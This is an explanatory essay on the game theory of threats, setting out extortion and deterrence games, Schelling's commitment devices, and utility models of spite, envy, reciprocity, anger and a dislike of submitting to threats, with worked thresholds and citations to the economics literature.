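# Commitment and Spite in Bargaining: Can a Utility Function Include a Dislike of Submitting to Threats?

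## Threats, payoffs and the problem of credible refusal

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply with a demand, where carrying out the harm would also leave the threatener worse off. Kidnappers, governments, trade unions and firms that warn a rival of a price war all make threats. Economists and philosophers study threats with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The word has a narrower meaning there than in ordinary speech. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, a threat is a claim made to motivate its recipient, so "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you" does not count, because the recipient can do nothing about the rain.

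An agent with a reputation for refusing threats receives fewer of them, because a threatener who foresees refusal expects to have the trouble of carrying out the threat and get nothing for it. Once a threat has arrived, though, refusing usually leaves the agent worse off than complying. A shopkeeper who refuses to pay protection money, for example, loses the shop, which is worth more than the payment. The shopkeeper therefore benefits from being expected to refuse but not from actually refusing, and a threatener who understands this has reason to ignore any earlier vow to refuse.

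An agent might escape this position because it hates giving in so much that it prefers to refuse. Or it might have no such hatred and refuse as a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, which it follows because the rule leaves it best off. An outside observer may not be able to tell which explanation is true.

### Material payoff and utility

An agent's material payoff is what it gains or loses in money, resources or fitness, excluding any feelings about how the gain or loss came about. Its utility function represents all its preferences numerically, including any that go beyond material payoff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a player may care about anything, and the mathematics doesn't require selfishness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if both had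 kept quiet. If they would feel so ashamed of this result that they would rather serve extra years than bring it about, that shame belongs in their utility functions. Including it means they are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so changing the payoffs in this way doesn't solve the original game.

The same caution applies to threats. Two people facing the same armed robber may be playing different games if one hates submitting and the other cares only about money.

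Theorists disagree about how much a utility function reveals about an agent's mind. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* traces the standard modern reading to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility as a purely technical concept. On this reading, utility is whatever an agent, judging by its behaviour, consistently acts to make more probable. Assigning an agent a utility function then implies nothing about its feelings, and it is hard to distinguish an agent that dislikes giving in from one that simply never does. Other theorists want game theory to explain how agents reason, and for them the difference is real. The games below therefore list material payoffs, and the first solutions assume that agents care only about those payoffs.

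### The extortion game

A threatener moves first and can either leave a target alone or make a threat. If it leaves the target alone, both get 0. If it makes a threat, the target can comply, which transfers 10 units from the target to the threatener, or refuse. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the threatener loses 5 units and the target loses 20.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion is feasible, gives an example with the same structure. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

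The extortion game stipulates that the threatener has already committed itself to harming the target if the target refuses. The threatener therefore has no decision left to make after the threat, and the target knows this. Without this stipulation, the threat would be empty. Harming the target after a refusal gains the threatener nothing and lowers its payoff by 5, so if it could still choose to walk away without loss, it would. The target would foresee this and refuse.

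Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last decision and working backwards. Once threatened, the target gets −10 by complying and −20 by refusing, so it complies. The threatener foresees this and makes the threat, because doing so yields 10 instead of 0. The resulting payoffs are (10, −10).

This solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player makes the best available choice at every point where it could move, including points that play never reaches. Nash equilibrium, an older and weaker standard, requires only that neither player could do better by changing its own plan while the other's stays fixed. The extortion game has a second Nash equilibrium that is much better for the target. In it, the target plans to refuse any threat, and the threatener, expecting refusal, makes none. The threatener has no reason to change its plan, because threatening would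 get it −5 instead of 0. Neither does the target, which gets 0 whatever it plans because no threat arrives. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because a target concerned only with material payoff would give in if threatened, preferring −10 to −20.

Refusal can deter threats without being certain. If the threatener thinks the target will refuse with probability p, the expected value of a threat to it is 10(1 − p) − 5p, or 10 − 15p, which is negative whenever p exceeds two thirds. A threatener motivated only by gain would therefore not threaten a target it thought seventy per cent likely to refuse. But it is hard for a target to build a reputation for refusing that often when everyone can see that complying would leave it better off.

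### The deterrence game and the ultimatum game

The second game, in which nobody opens with a threat, comes from *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), an experimental study of whether anger can make threats of punishment believable. Player 1 chooses Share or Grab. Share ends the game with 7 for Player 1 and 13 for Player 2. After Grab, Player 2 must either Accept, which gives 17 to Player 1 and 3 to Player 2, or Punish, which leaves both with 0. These payoffs are amounts of money, which the economists distinguish from the players' utilities because frustration and anger may alter the utilities.

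| Game | Outcome | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Extortion | Threat, target complies | 10 | −10 |
| Extortion | Threat, target refuses, harm follows | −5 | −20 |
| Deterrence | Share | 7 | 13 |
| Deterrence | Grab, then Accept | 17 | 3 |
| Deterrence | Grab, then Punish | 0 | 0 |

If both players care only about money, the reasoning is the same as before. After Grab, Player 2 prefers 3 to 0 and accepts. Player 1 foresees this, prefers 17 to 7, and grabs. Grab followed by Accept is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, and it leaves Player 2 with 10 less than Share would have.

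Punish plays the same role in the deterrence game as refusal does in the extortion game. Player 2 would like Player 1 to expect punishment, because Grab is worth less to Player 1 than Share if the chance of punishment exceeds 10 in 17, or about 59 per cent. But once Player 1 has grabbed, Player 2 must give up the remaining 3 units to punish. This is much less than the 10 extra units that the target of extortion loses by refusing, so a fairly mild motive could be enough to make Player 2 punish. The two games also differ in who makes the threat. In the deterrence game, any threat would come from Player 2, who might warn Player 1 in advance that grabbing will lead to punishment.

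Dufwenberg and colleagues liken their game to a small version of the ultimatum game, a standard experiment on bargaining. Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory, describes the rules in *Ultimatum Game*. An experimenter provides $10 for two people to divide, once. A proposer suggests a split. The responder either accepts it, and both get their shares, or refuses, and both get nothing. Yudkowsky reports that, if offers are in whole dollars, the standard academic analysis predicts that the responder will accept $1, since $1 is better than nothing, and that the proposer will therefore offer $1. He rejects this analysis, arguing that a responder whose reasoning the proposer can predict should consider how its replies affect the offer.

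### Threats, offers and hard bargaining

A responder who turns down $1 is not resisting extortion in the sense that a kidnapper's target is, but the payoffs alone do not show why. Once the threat has been made in the extortion game, compliance leaves the threatener 15 better off than refusal would, and the target 10 better off. Both gain, as a buyer and a seller do from a sale. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the general point that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade.

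Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. Both definitions depend on a comparison with some other situation, which philosophers call the baseline. In the extortion game, the baseline is the outcome without a threat, (0, 0). Relative to that baseline, the target loses 10 by complying and 20 by refusing.

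Hard bargaining differs from a threat because the weaker party can walk away to the baseline. Yudkowsky's example is a used car that is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only interested buyer. If the buyer refuses to pay more than $5,300, he takes nine tenths of the benefit from the trade, but the owner is still $300 better off selling than not selling. A change for the worse is not always a threat either. A course handout on ethics, *Coercion* (2026), gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's case of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were last week, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

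The choice of baseline is contested, and a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article on coercion shows why. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, which Nozick calls the statistical baseline, because the slave can avoid a beating he would otherwise have received. But it is a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating him or owning him at all. Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Kiener reports that Joel Feinberg criticised Nozick's understanding of the baselines and that Daniel Lyons objected to letting the recipient's preference decide between them.

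A threat can be defined without moral terms. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that one possible default is what an agent would have done if it were simply maximizing its own utility. This works well for the extortion game, where a threatener with no hope of extracting anything would be unlikely to spend 5 units on hurting a stranger. It works less well for Nozick's case, because an owner who beats people for pleasure would count as making an offer when he proposes to stop.

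The deterrence game is also hard to classify, because Grab leaves Player 2 with 10 less than Share would but 3 more than nothing. An agent that resists threats but accepts poor bargains needs a way to distinguish them, whether its resistance comes from a dislike or from a rule.

### Commitment

The extortion game assumes that the threatener is bound to carry out the harm. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) examines how anyone could bind themselves in this way. A commitment is anything that makes an agent sure to do something later that it would otherwise have reason not to do. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", so losing an option can be an advantage. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory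 rather than the book itself.

His main illustration is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The buyer no longer needs to bluff, because he can show the seller the contract. The seller can then take $16,000 or keep the house.

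Schelling lists the device's weaknesses. The seller may find the third party and pay a modest sum for the buyer's release. The commitment is useless if the seller does not know about it or understand it. The seller might also prefer to withhold the house "in sheer spite", in which case the contract fails.

Threats of mutual harm need commitment more than most bargaining positions do, since the threatener has no incentive to carry them out before the event or after it. The threatener wants to be bound because a binding threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns which party to an accident still had the power to prevent it. The committed threatener gives up its own power to prevent the damage and leaves the decision to the target. For example, a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves the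 other driver to prevent the crash.

Targets can use the same tactic if they act first. A police officer who writes the licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver makes it pointless for the driver to threaten him. Some trucks carry a sign saying the driver does not control the alarm and locks. A racketeer cannot sell protection to someone he cannot find. In the extortion game, if the target visibly bound itself to refuse before the threatener committed, the threatener would have to choose between payoffs of 0 and −5.

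The outcome depends on when each side commits. Schelling remarks that being out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat does no good if the sender is already committed to it. If both sides commit without knowing that the other has, the outcome is (−5, −20), the worst for both.

### Two ways to make refusal credible

Most of these devices, such as contracts, locks, audiences and agents with fixed instructions, are external to the person who uses them. They are not always available, and Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have any simple, universal way to commit themselves. A target without such a device has to rely on its own disposition to make its refusal credible.

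One way is to change what the agent wants. Schelling observed that a threatener might pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept damage to himself, but thought this option was probably most open to "the truly revengeful". The same holds for a target. If its dislike of complying (submission aversion) outweighs the 10 units that compliance would save, refusing is its best choice when it has to decide. Spite, a preference for another's loss for its own sake, can have the same effect if it is strong enough. Either way, the refusal satisfies subgame perfection even though the material payoffs are unchanged, and a threatener who knows the target's preferences and threatens only for gain will leave it alone.

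The other way is to change how the agent chooses. The agent still cares only about its material payoff, but it compares whole policies, as some decision theories recommend, instead of choosing the best action at each turn. Against a threatener who can predict it and wants only to profit, a policy of complying yields −10 and a policy of refusing yields 0, so the agent adopts refusal and keeps to it even if a threat arrives. Both kinds of agent do worse against a threatener who makes the threat regardless of the target's disposition and carries it out if refused. They end up with −20, while an agent that gave in would get −10.

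## Spite, envy, anger and submission aversion as terms in a utility function

A target may prefer refusing to complying because it wants the other party to lose, minds having less than the other party, wants to repay hostility, is angry at an unexpected loss, or dislikes giving in as such. Economists have written formulas for all of these motives except the dislike of giving in. Each of their formulas can make an agent value another's loss, so it helps to start with a general version:

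utility = own material payoff − w × other's material payoff

The weight w is the amount the agent would give up to make the other party lose one unit. In the deterrence game, accepting after Grab is worth 3 − 17w to Player 2 and punishing is worth 0, so she punishes if w exceeds 3/17, or about 0.18. In the extortion game, complying is worth −10 − 10w to the target. Refusing is worth −20 + 5w, because the threatener's loss of 5 counts in favour of refusal. The target therefore refuses if w exceeds 2/3. This threshold is higher because the target gives up 10 to lower the threatener's payoff by 15, whereas Player 2 gives up only 3 to lower Player 1's by 17.

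Spite, envy, reciprocity and anger differ in what determines w. Submission aversion doesn't involve w at all.

### Spite

For a purely spiteful agent, w is a constant, σ, which applies to everyone at all times and needs no provocation. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, puts spite on the same scale as altruism. Each player has a coefficient between −1 and 1, which is negative for spiteful players, zero for selfish ones and positive for altruists. These limits mean that nobody cares more about another player's payoff than about their own. With two players, the utility of a player with coefficient a, facing an opponent with coefficient b, is

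own payoff + [(a + λb) / (1 + λ)] × other's payoff

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. If λ is 0, the opponent's character doesn't matter, and σ is simply −a. If λ is positive, players are harsher towards opponents they believe to be spiteful. Levine needed a positive λ because constant spite did not fit the data from ultimatum experiments: players spiteful enough to reject so many offers would also have made greedier offers themselves.

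Levine fitted coefficients to experimental data and got −0.9 for a fifth of players, −0.22 for about half and 0.29 for the rest, with λ at 0.45. With these values, a player from the middle group has a w of 0.43 towards someone she takes to be from the most spiteful group, 0.22 towards someone like herself and 0.06 towards an altruist. She would punish Grab unless she thought Player 1 was an altruist, but she would always comply in the extortion game. A player from the most spiteful group would refuse extortion unless he took the threatener for an altruist, in which case his w would fall to 0.53.

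Players in this model can't see each other's coefficients, so they infer them from behaviour. A greedy move is evidence of spite, so choosing Grab can raise Player 2's w. But she is reacting to how spiteful Player 1 seems, not to whether the move was fair.

### Envy

An envious agent wants another person to lose only while that person is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), include envy in a broader motive that they call inequity aversion. For two players, utility is

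own payoff − α × (amount by which the agent is behind) − β × (amount by which the agent is ahead)

where an agent that is behind counts as ahead by zero, and the reverse. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They put no upper limit on α.

If Player 2 accepts after Grab, she ends up 14 behind, which is worth 3 − 14α to her. If she punishes, both players have 0, so she punishes if α exceeds 3/14, or about 0.21. In the extortion game, the answer depends on how rich the two parties were at the start. If they started equal, complying leaves the target 20 behind and refusing leaves it 15 behind. The target compares −10 − 20α with −20 − 15α and refuses if α exceeds 2. This is a lot of envy, but Fehr and Schmidt think some people have an α as high as 4. Such a person, when behind, would pay a dollar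 to cost the other person $1.25.

These thresholds are equivalent to the thresholds for spite. The utility of an agent who is behind equals (1 + α) × own payoff − α × other's payoff, and dividing this by 1 + α does not change any choice. Envy therefore works like spite with w = α/(1 + α), so the thresholds of 3/14 and 2 for envy become 3/17 and 2/3 for spite. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, also treat aversion to being behind as equivalent to spite in their model of the ultimatum game. They prove that a responder sets a minimum acceptable offer above zero if and only if she is at least somewhat spiteful. Their agents can also have a moral concern, which makes them choose partly as if everyone else would act the same way. This concern can raise a spiteful responder's minimum offer, but it can't raise the minimum above zero without spite.

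Envy and spite lead to different choices once the agent is ahead. A target that started at least 20 richer than the threatener would not fall behind by complying, so no amount of envy would make it refuse. A spiteful target would still refuse if σ exceeded 2/3.

### Reciprocity towards unkind intentions

If a computer had chosen Grab on Player 1's behalf, a sufficiently envious Player 2 would still punish Player 1, though many people would think it unreasonable to blame him for a move he didn't choose. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, proposes that people will sacrifice their own payoff to help those who are being kind to them and hurt those who are being unkind. Kindness here depends on intentions, which depend on what the person expects to happen. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, point out that the same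 move can be kind if the mover expects one reply and unkind if he expects another. A move is neither kind nor unkind if the mover had no alternative.

In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, utility is

own payoff + Y × (kindness to the other) × (other's kindness, as the agent perceives it)

where Y measures how much the agent cares about reciprocity. A player's kindness is the payoff he means to give the other person, minus a reference payoff that depends on what else he could have given. Multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so being unkind to an unkind person raises the agent's utility.

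Here the reference payoff is halfway between the best and the worst that the other player could have chosen to give. If Player 2 thinks Player 1 grabbed because he expected her to accept, then in her view he meant to give her 3 when he could have given her 13. The halfway point is 8, so his kindness is −5. Then w is 5Y, and Player 2 punishes if Y exceeds 3/85, or about 0.035. In the extortion game, a threatener who expects compliance means to give the target −10 when he could have given it 0, so his kindness is again −5. The target refuses if Y exceeds 2/15, or about 0.13.

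Rabin's model treats each player as choosing a complete strategy once, without following how the game unfolds. This suits threats poorly, because a player decides whether to refuse after the threat has been made. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. Rabin's model allows an equilibrium in which the second player cooperates even if the first has just defected, although a person motivated by reciprocity would have good reason to retaliate. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, players revise their opinion of each other's kindness after every move and act on their current opinion.

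### Anger

People also become hostile when things turn out worse than they expected, whether or not anyone meant them harm. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, build a model of anger from this observation, which they take from psychology. An agent's frustration is the gap between the payoff it originally expected and the best payoff it can now expect to get, or zero if there is no shortfall. The simplest version of utility is then

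own payoff − θ × frustration × other's payoff

where θ measures how strongly frustration turns into aggression. Here w equals θ × frustration, so anger works like spite that comes and goes with disappointment.

If Player 2 expected Share, she expected 13. After Grab the best she can get is 3, so her frustration is 10 and accepting is worth 3 − 170θ. She punishes if θ exceeds 3/170, or about 0.018. If she expected Grab and planned to accept it, she expected only 3, so she has no frustration and accepts however large θ is. Likewise, a target who expected no threat has a frustration of 10 when one arrives, and refuses extortion if θ exceeds 1/15. But a shopkeeper who pays protection money every week expects to pay it again, so in this model he feels no anger and does not refuse.

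An agent's plans for its own behaviour also matter, because they affect what it expects to receive. Suppose θ is 0.04 and Player 2 thinks Share and Grab equally likely. If she plans to accept a Grab, she expects 8, so her frustration after a Grab is 5 and w is 0.2, which is high enough that she punishes. If she plans to punish, she expects only 6.5, so her frustration is 3.5 and w is 0.14, which is low enough that she accepts. She would abandon either plan after a Grab, so the only plan she can keep is to punish with some probability between 0 and 1.

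Battigalli and colleagues also consider whom a frustrated agent blames. An agent with simple anger lashes out at whoever is available, like a handyman who hits his thumb with a hammer and takes it out on his apprentice. Other agents might get angry only with people whose actions caused the loss, or only with people who intended it. In two-player games where one player moves and the other responds, a responder with simple anger behaves the same as one who blames actions, because the first mover is the only person there to blame.

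Requiring bad intentions for blame rules out an equilibrium in which Player 1 shares because Player 2 would punish a Grab. In such an equilibrium, Player 2 is certain that Player 1 intends to share, and the standard solution concept does not let her revise that belief. If he grabs, she concludes that he did so by mistake, so she doesn't blame him and accepts. Battigalli and colleagues themselves question the assumption that players never revise their beliefs about each other's plans. The result also seems less relevant to extortion, since people don't make extortion threats by accident.

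Battigalli and colleagues define a threat as a plan by the second mover that would make the first mover worse off for taking what would otherwise be his most profitable action, and that would benefit the second mover if the first mover adjusted to it. The plan doesn't have to be spoken. Punish is a threat in this sense, and so is the target's refusal in the extortion game. They prove that when the second mover has such a threat, strong enough anger can make it credible, provided that the anger doesn't depend on bad intentions. When no such threat exists, anger doesn't change the outcome of any equilibrium in which the players don't randomize.

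### Submission aversion

A submission-averse agent subtracts a penalty s from its utility if it complies with a threat, so the target of extortion refuses if s exceeds the 10 units that complying would save. In the deterrence game, if Player 2 regards accepting as giving in to Player 1, accepting is worth 3 − s, and she punishes if s exceeds 3. If she regards Grab as a hard bargain, she accepts no matter how large s is. Unlike a submission-averse agent, a spiteful agent doesn't need to distinguish threats from hard bargains.

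Suppose nobody has threatened anyone, and an agent can pay 1 to destroy 2 of a stranger's wealth. For a spiteful agent, this is worth −1 + 2σ, which is positive if σ exceeds 1/2. A submission-averse agent would keep its money however large s is, because there is no threat to comply with and it would lose 1 for no gain. An envious agent would also keep its money if it were as rich as the stranger.

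Refusing extortion requires a σ above 2/3, so anyone who refuses purely out of constant spite would also pay to destroy the stranger's wealth. Someone with a σ just above 3/17 would punish Grab but would not pay to destroy the stranger's wealth.

Changing the threatener's payoffs also changes how much spite a target needs to refuse, but it does not change how much submission aversion is needed. Suppose the threatener demands that the target burn 10 units instead of handing them over. Complying now leaves the threatener with 0, so a spiteful target values compliance at −10 and refusal, as before, at −20 + 5σ. The target would refuse only if σ exceeded 2, which is above the limit Levine allows. If the target instead had to hand over the 10 units, but carrying out the harm cost the threatener 15 rather than 5, σ would only need to exceed 0.4. In both cases a submission-averse target still refuses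 if s exceeds 10, because its own losses are unchanged and it does not care about the threatener's.

| Motive | What triggers it | Punishes Grab if | Refuses extortion if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | Nothing; it is always present | σ > 3/17 | σ > 2/3 |
| Envy | Being behind | α > 3/14 | α > 2, with equal starting wealth |
| Reciprocity | An unkind intention | Y > 3/85, if Player 1 expected acceptance | Y > 2/15, if the threatener expected compliance |
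| Anger | An unexpected loss | θ > 3/170, if Player 2 expected Share | θ > 1/15, if the target expected no threat |
| Submission aversion | Complying with a threat | s > 3, if accepting counts as complying | s > 10 |

The table doesn't rank the motives by strength, because the parameters have different units. Doubling all the material payoffs would leave the thresholds for spite and envy unchanged, halve those for reciprocity and anger, and double those for submission aversion. So according to these formulas, higher stakes make an angry agent more likely to refuse and a submission-averse agent less likely to.

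Rabin's intuition is that concern for fairness influences behavior less as the stakes rise. He expects most people to reject 10 cents out of $1, and the vast majority to accept $1 million out of $10 million. In his model, the equilibria come to resemble ordinary Nash equilibria as the stakes grow. A fixed penalty for submission has a similar effect, since any s becomes negligible if refusing means losing enough. The anger formula predicts the opposite, which is a reason not to trust it far beyond the modest sums in laboratory games. Levine gives the same warning about his own formula, which is also linear in money.

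### Preferences that depend on beliefs

Ordinary game theory assigns each player one utility number for each end point of a game. Spite and envy fit this framework easily, because anyone who knows the final payoffs can calculate them. Submission aversion also fits, because the theory allows end points with the same material payoffs to have different utilities. For example, losing 10 by complying with a threat can have a different utility from losing 10 in a bad investment. Players in Levine's model have beliefs about each other, but these concern a fixed fact, the opponent's coefficient. Game theorists have standard methods for handling that kind of uncertainty.

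Fixed utilities for the end points cannot represent anger, because anger depends on what Player 2 expected. Suppose θ is 0.05. If she expected Share, accepting after Grab is worth 3 − 8.5, or −5.5, which is worse than the 0 she gets from punishing. If she expected Grab and planned to accept it, accepting is worth 3, which is better than 0. The end points and the amounts of money are the same in both cases, so a fixed utility for accepting would have to be both lower and higher than the utility for punishing.

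Rabin makes the same argument about reciprocity, using a couple who want to go out together but disagree about where. Player 1 (he) prefers the opera, and Player 2 (she) prefers a boxing match. Suppose he believes that she is going to the boxing and expects him to be there. She is not being unkind, so he goes to the boxing too. Now suppose he believes that she is going to the boxing but expects him to be at the opera. She is giving up her own enjoyment to spoil his, and if he resents this enough, he would rather go to the opera alone than join her. His preference reverses even though her action is the same in both cases, so no fixed table of payoffs can represent his preferences.

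Theorists deal with this by letting utility depend on beliefs as well as outcomes. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced this approach, called psychological game theory, in 1989. In their main analysis, only the beliefs that players hold at the start of the game affect utility. The later models of reciprocity and anger also need beliefs that change during play, since a player can't be surprised by a move before it happens. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter but leave them out of their formula, because psychological game theory is much harder to apply and Rabin's model covers only two players.

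We can tell these preferences apart by changing an outcome that never occurs. If the result of Share changes from (7, 13) to (16, 4) and the rest of the deterrence game stays the same, Grab lowers Player 2's payoff by only 1 instead of 10. If she expected Share, she now has much less to be disappointed about, so the θ she needs to punish rises tenfold, from 3/170 to 3/17. The thresholds for spite and envy don't change, because they depend only on the outcomes still available after Grab. The threshold for submission aversion stays at 3, although a person might find it harder to see accepting a loss of 1 as submission.

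### How a message can make a threat credible

An angry agent's preferences depend on what it expected, so words alone can change its preferences by changing its expectations. Dufwenberg and colleagues analyze this in the deterrence game. With a large enough θ, the game has two equilibria in which the players don't randomize. In one, both players expect Grab, and Player 2 accepts it because she isn't frustrated. In the other, both expect Share, and Player 1 shares because a Grab would frustrate Player 2 enough that she would punish it.

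Suppose Player 2 can either send a threat before the game starts or say nothing. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which she threatens and Player 1 shares, whereas he would have grabbed if she had said nothing. Player 1 believes the threat and plans to share. Player 2 knows this, so she expects 13. If he grabbed anyway, she would be 10 short of what she expected, and with a θ above 3/170 she would rather punish than accept. The threat is credible because Player 1's belief in it raises her expectations enough that she would carry it out. If she says nothing, she expects Grab, feels no frustration when it comes, and accepts, so she prefers to threaten.

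This result depends on how quickly expectations adjust. Dufwenberg and colleagues measure frustration against what a player expected just before the latest move. At the start, Player 2 plans to threaten and so expects 13. If they measured frustration against that first expectation instead, she would be angry about a Grab even after staying silent, and Player 1 would have to share whether or not she had made the threat.

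The proof also shows only that a message can work. There is another equilibrium in which Player 1 ignores the threat. Player 2 knows this, so she expects Grab and accepts it calmly. A threat's credibility depends on whether the players share a habit of taking threats seriously, and the theory doesn't explain where that habit comes from.

If Player 2's spite is constant, a threat from her cannot change what Player 1 expects. If he knows that σ is above 3/17, he expects punishment even without a warning, and if he knows that it is below, no warning will convince him. If he is unsure of σ, he still learns nothing from a threat, because Player 2 would send the same one whether or not she is spiteful. In either case, she gets more from Share than from anything that can follow Grab.

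Ordinary game theory can make words count if accepting a Grab after threatening to punish it is a different end point from accepting one after saying nothing. If breaking her word lowered Player 2's utility by more than 3 units, she would carry out her threat, and her preferences would still fit on a fixed list of utilities. Standard models of cheap talk exclude this by assuming that messages don't change utilities. So credible messages alone don't require psychological game theory. It is needed when an agent's preference between the same two end points depends on what the agent expected, as with anger.

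A threat could also anger its recipient. Suppose Player 1 expected to grab and get 17, then hears a threat he believes. The best he can now get is 7, so his frustration is 10. Sharing is worth 7 − 130θ to him, where θ is his own, and grabbing and being punished is worth 0. If θ exceeds 7/130, or about 0.054, he would rather grab and leave both players with nothing than give in.

Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that this defiance cannot be part of an equilibrium without randomization. If Player 2 foresaw that her threat would provoke a Grab and that she would then punish it, she would expect a payoff of 0 after making the threat. Accepting the Grab would give her 3, more than she expected, so she would feel no frustration and would accept. Player 1 would then have no punishment to defy.

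## When a dislike of submitting benefits the agent who has it

In the extortion game, if the target dislikes giving in enough to refuse, that dislike lowers its material payoff by 10 units each time someone threatens it. The dislike can benefit the target materially only by preventing threats, which requires threateners to know or suspect that the target has it.

### Emotions as commitments

Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go. She promises not to go to the police, but once she is free she will have no reason to keep the promise. They both know this, so he reluctantly kills her. Schelling suggested that she could confess to a crime of her own, or commit one in front of him, so that he could expose her if she talked. Prospect magazine objected that few victims have anything as bad as kidnapping to confess.

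Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, proposed that emotions can bind people to their commitments. Someone who would feel terrible about breaking her word will keep it, so a kidnapper who could see this about her could safely release her if she promised not to identify him. Economists usually take people's tastes as given, but Frank asked which tastes a self-interested person would want to have. Someone known to blush when lying may get caught in a lie, but has an advantage wherever people need to trust each other.

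Jack Hirshleifer applied the idea to threats as well as promises in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) gives anger the same role as guilt, according to Collins (2012) in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Guilt stops people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and anger makes them punish cheats they would let go if they calculated calmly. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, give the example of a house seller so outraged by a low offer that he storms out. He might get a better price than a calm seller would, because the buyer can believe he would rather lose the sale than accept a low offer.

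An emotion can benefit a person who doesn't know what it is for. Reed and DeScioli point out that disgust protected people from infection long before anyone discovered microbes. The same reasoning applies to animals. *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021), a Japanese review of Frank's 1987 paper, gives the example of a wolf that fights intruders. The wolf may be badly hurt, but if other wolves know that it will fight, it generally does better than a wolf that retreats.

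According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, Frank thinks calculating, selfish people would do much worse over time than the impulsive, emotional people most of us are. Whether this holds for resisting threats depends on who makes the threats and what they can see.

Suppose a self-interested target could choose its own submission aversion, s, before meeting a threatener who will know what it chose. If the demand is always 10, any s above 10 makes refusal credible, and raising s further adds nothing. But a threatener might ask for less. The target will comply with a demand of d if d + s is less than 20, so a threatener can still extract almost 8 from a target with an s of 12. Each extra unit of s lowers the most a threatener can extract by one unit, until s reaches 20 and no demand is worth making. An agent able to rewrite its own preferences could actually make this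 choice.

### When threateners can see who will refuse

A refuser is a target with enough submission aversion to refuse the demand for 10, and a complier is a target with none. Each target meets one threatener. A share ε of threateners are unconditional, meaning they threaten everyone and always carry out the harm if refused. The rest are strategic and threaten only if they expect to gain.

If threateners can see which targets are refusers, the strategic ones don't threaten them. A refuser then loses 20 with probability ε, for an average payoff of −20ε. A complier loses 10, because every threatener demands payment from it. Refusing is better on average if ε is below 1/2.

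With an ε of 0.1, refusers lose an average of 2 instead of 10, but the losses are uneven. Nine refusers in ten lose nothing, while the tenth loses 20, twice what it would have lost by complying, and gets no benefit from being the kind of target that others leave alone.

The limit of 1/2 depends on the ratio of the demand to the harm. If the demand is d, the harm is H, and a fraction ε of threateners is unconditional, a refuser averages −Hε and a complier gets −d, so refusing is better if ε is below d/H. If threateners demand 1 unit and would destroy 20, refusing is better only if fewer than one threatener in twenty is unconditional. A strong dislike of submitting is therefore least useful when the demand is small relative to the threatened harm.

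A dislike of submitting is much more likely to benefit the agent in the deterrence game. Suppose a share g of first movers grab regardless of what they expect to happen, and the others grab only if they expect to gain. A second mover known to punish gets 13 from those who respond to incentives and 0 from those who don't, an average of 13(1 − g). One known to accept always gets 3. Being known to punish is better as long as g is below 10/13, about 77 per cent. The threshold is this high because, compared with accepting, punishing loses only 3 when deterrence fails and gains 10 when it works.

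### Letting material payoff select the preferences

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, which models how agents come to have preferences they didn't choose. Agents act on whatever preferences they have, and the preferences whose owners get the most material payoff become more common. They might spread through reproduction, or because people copy and teach what seems to work. A refuser in such a model refuses because it hates giving in, not to maximize its material payoff, but that payoff determines how many agents like it there will be later.

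In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Guth (1995) explains why victims strike back when it is too late to prevent the damage. He shows that mutants with an incentive to return harm can reproduce more successfully than agents without one.

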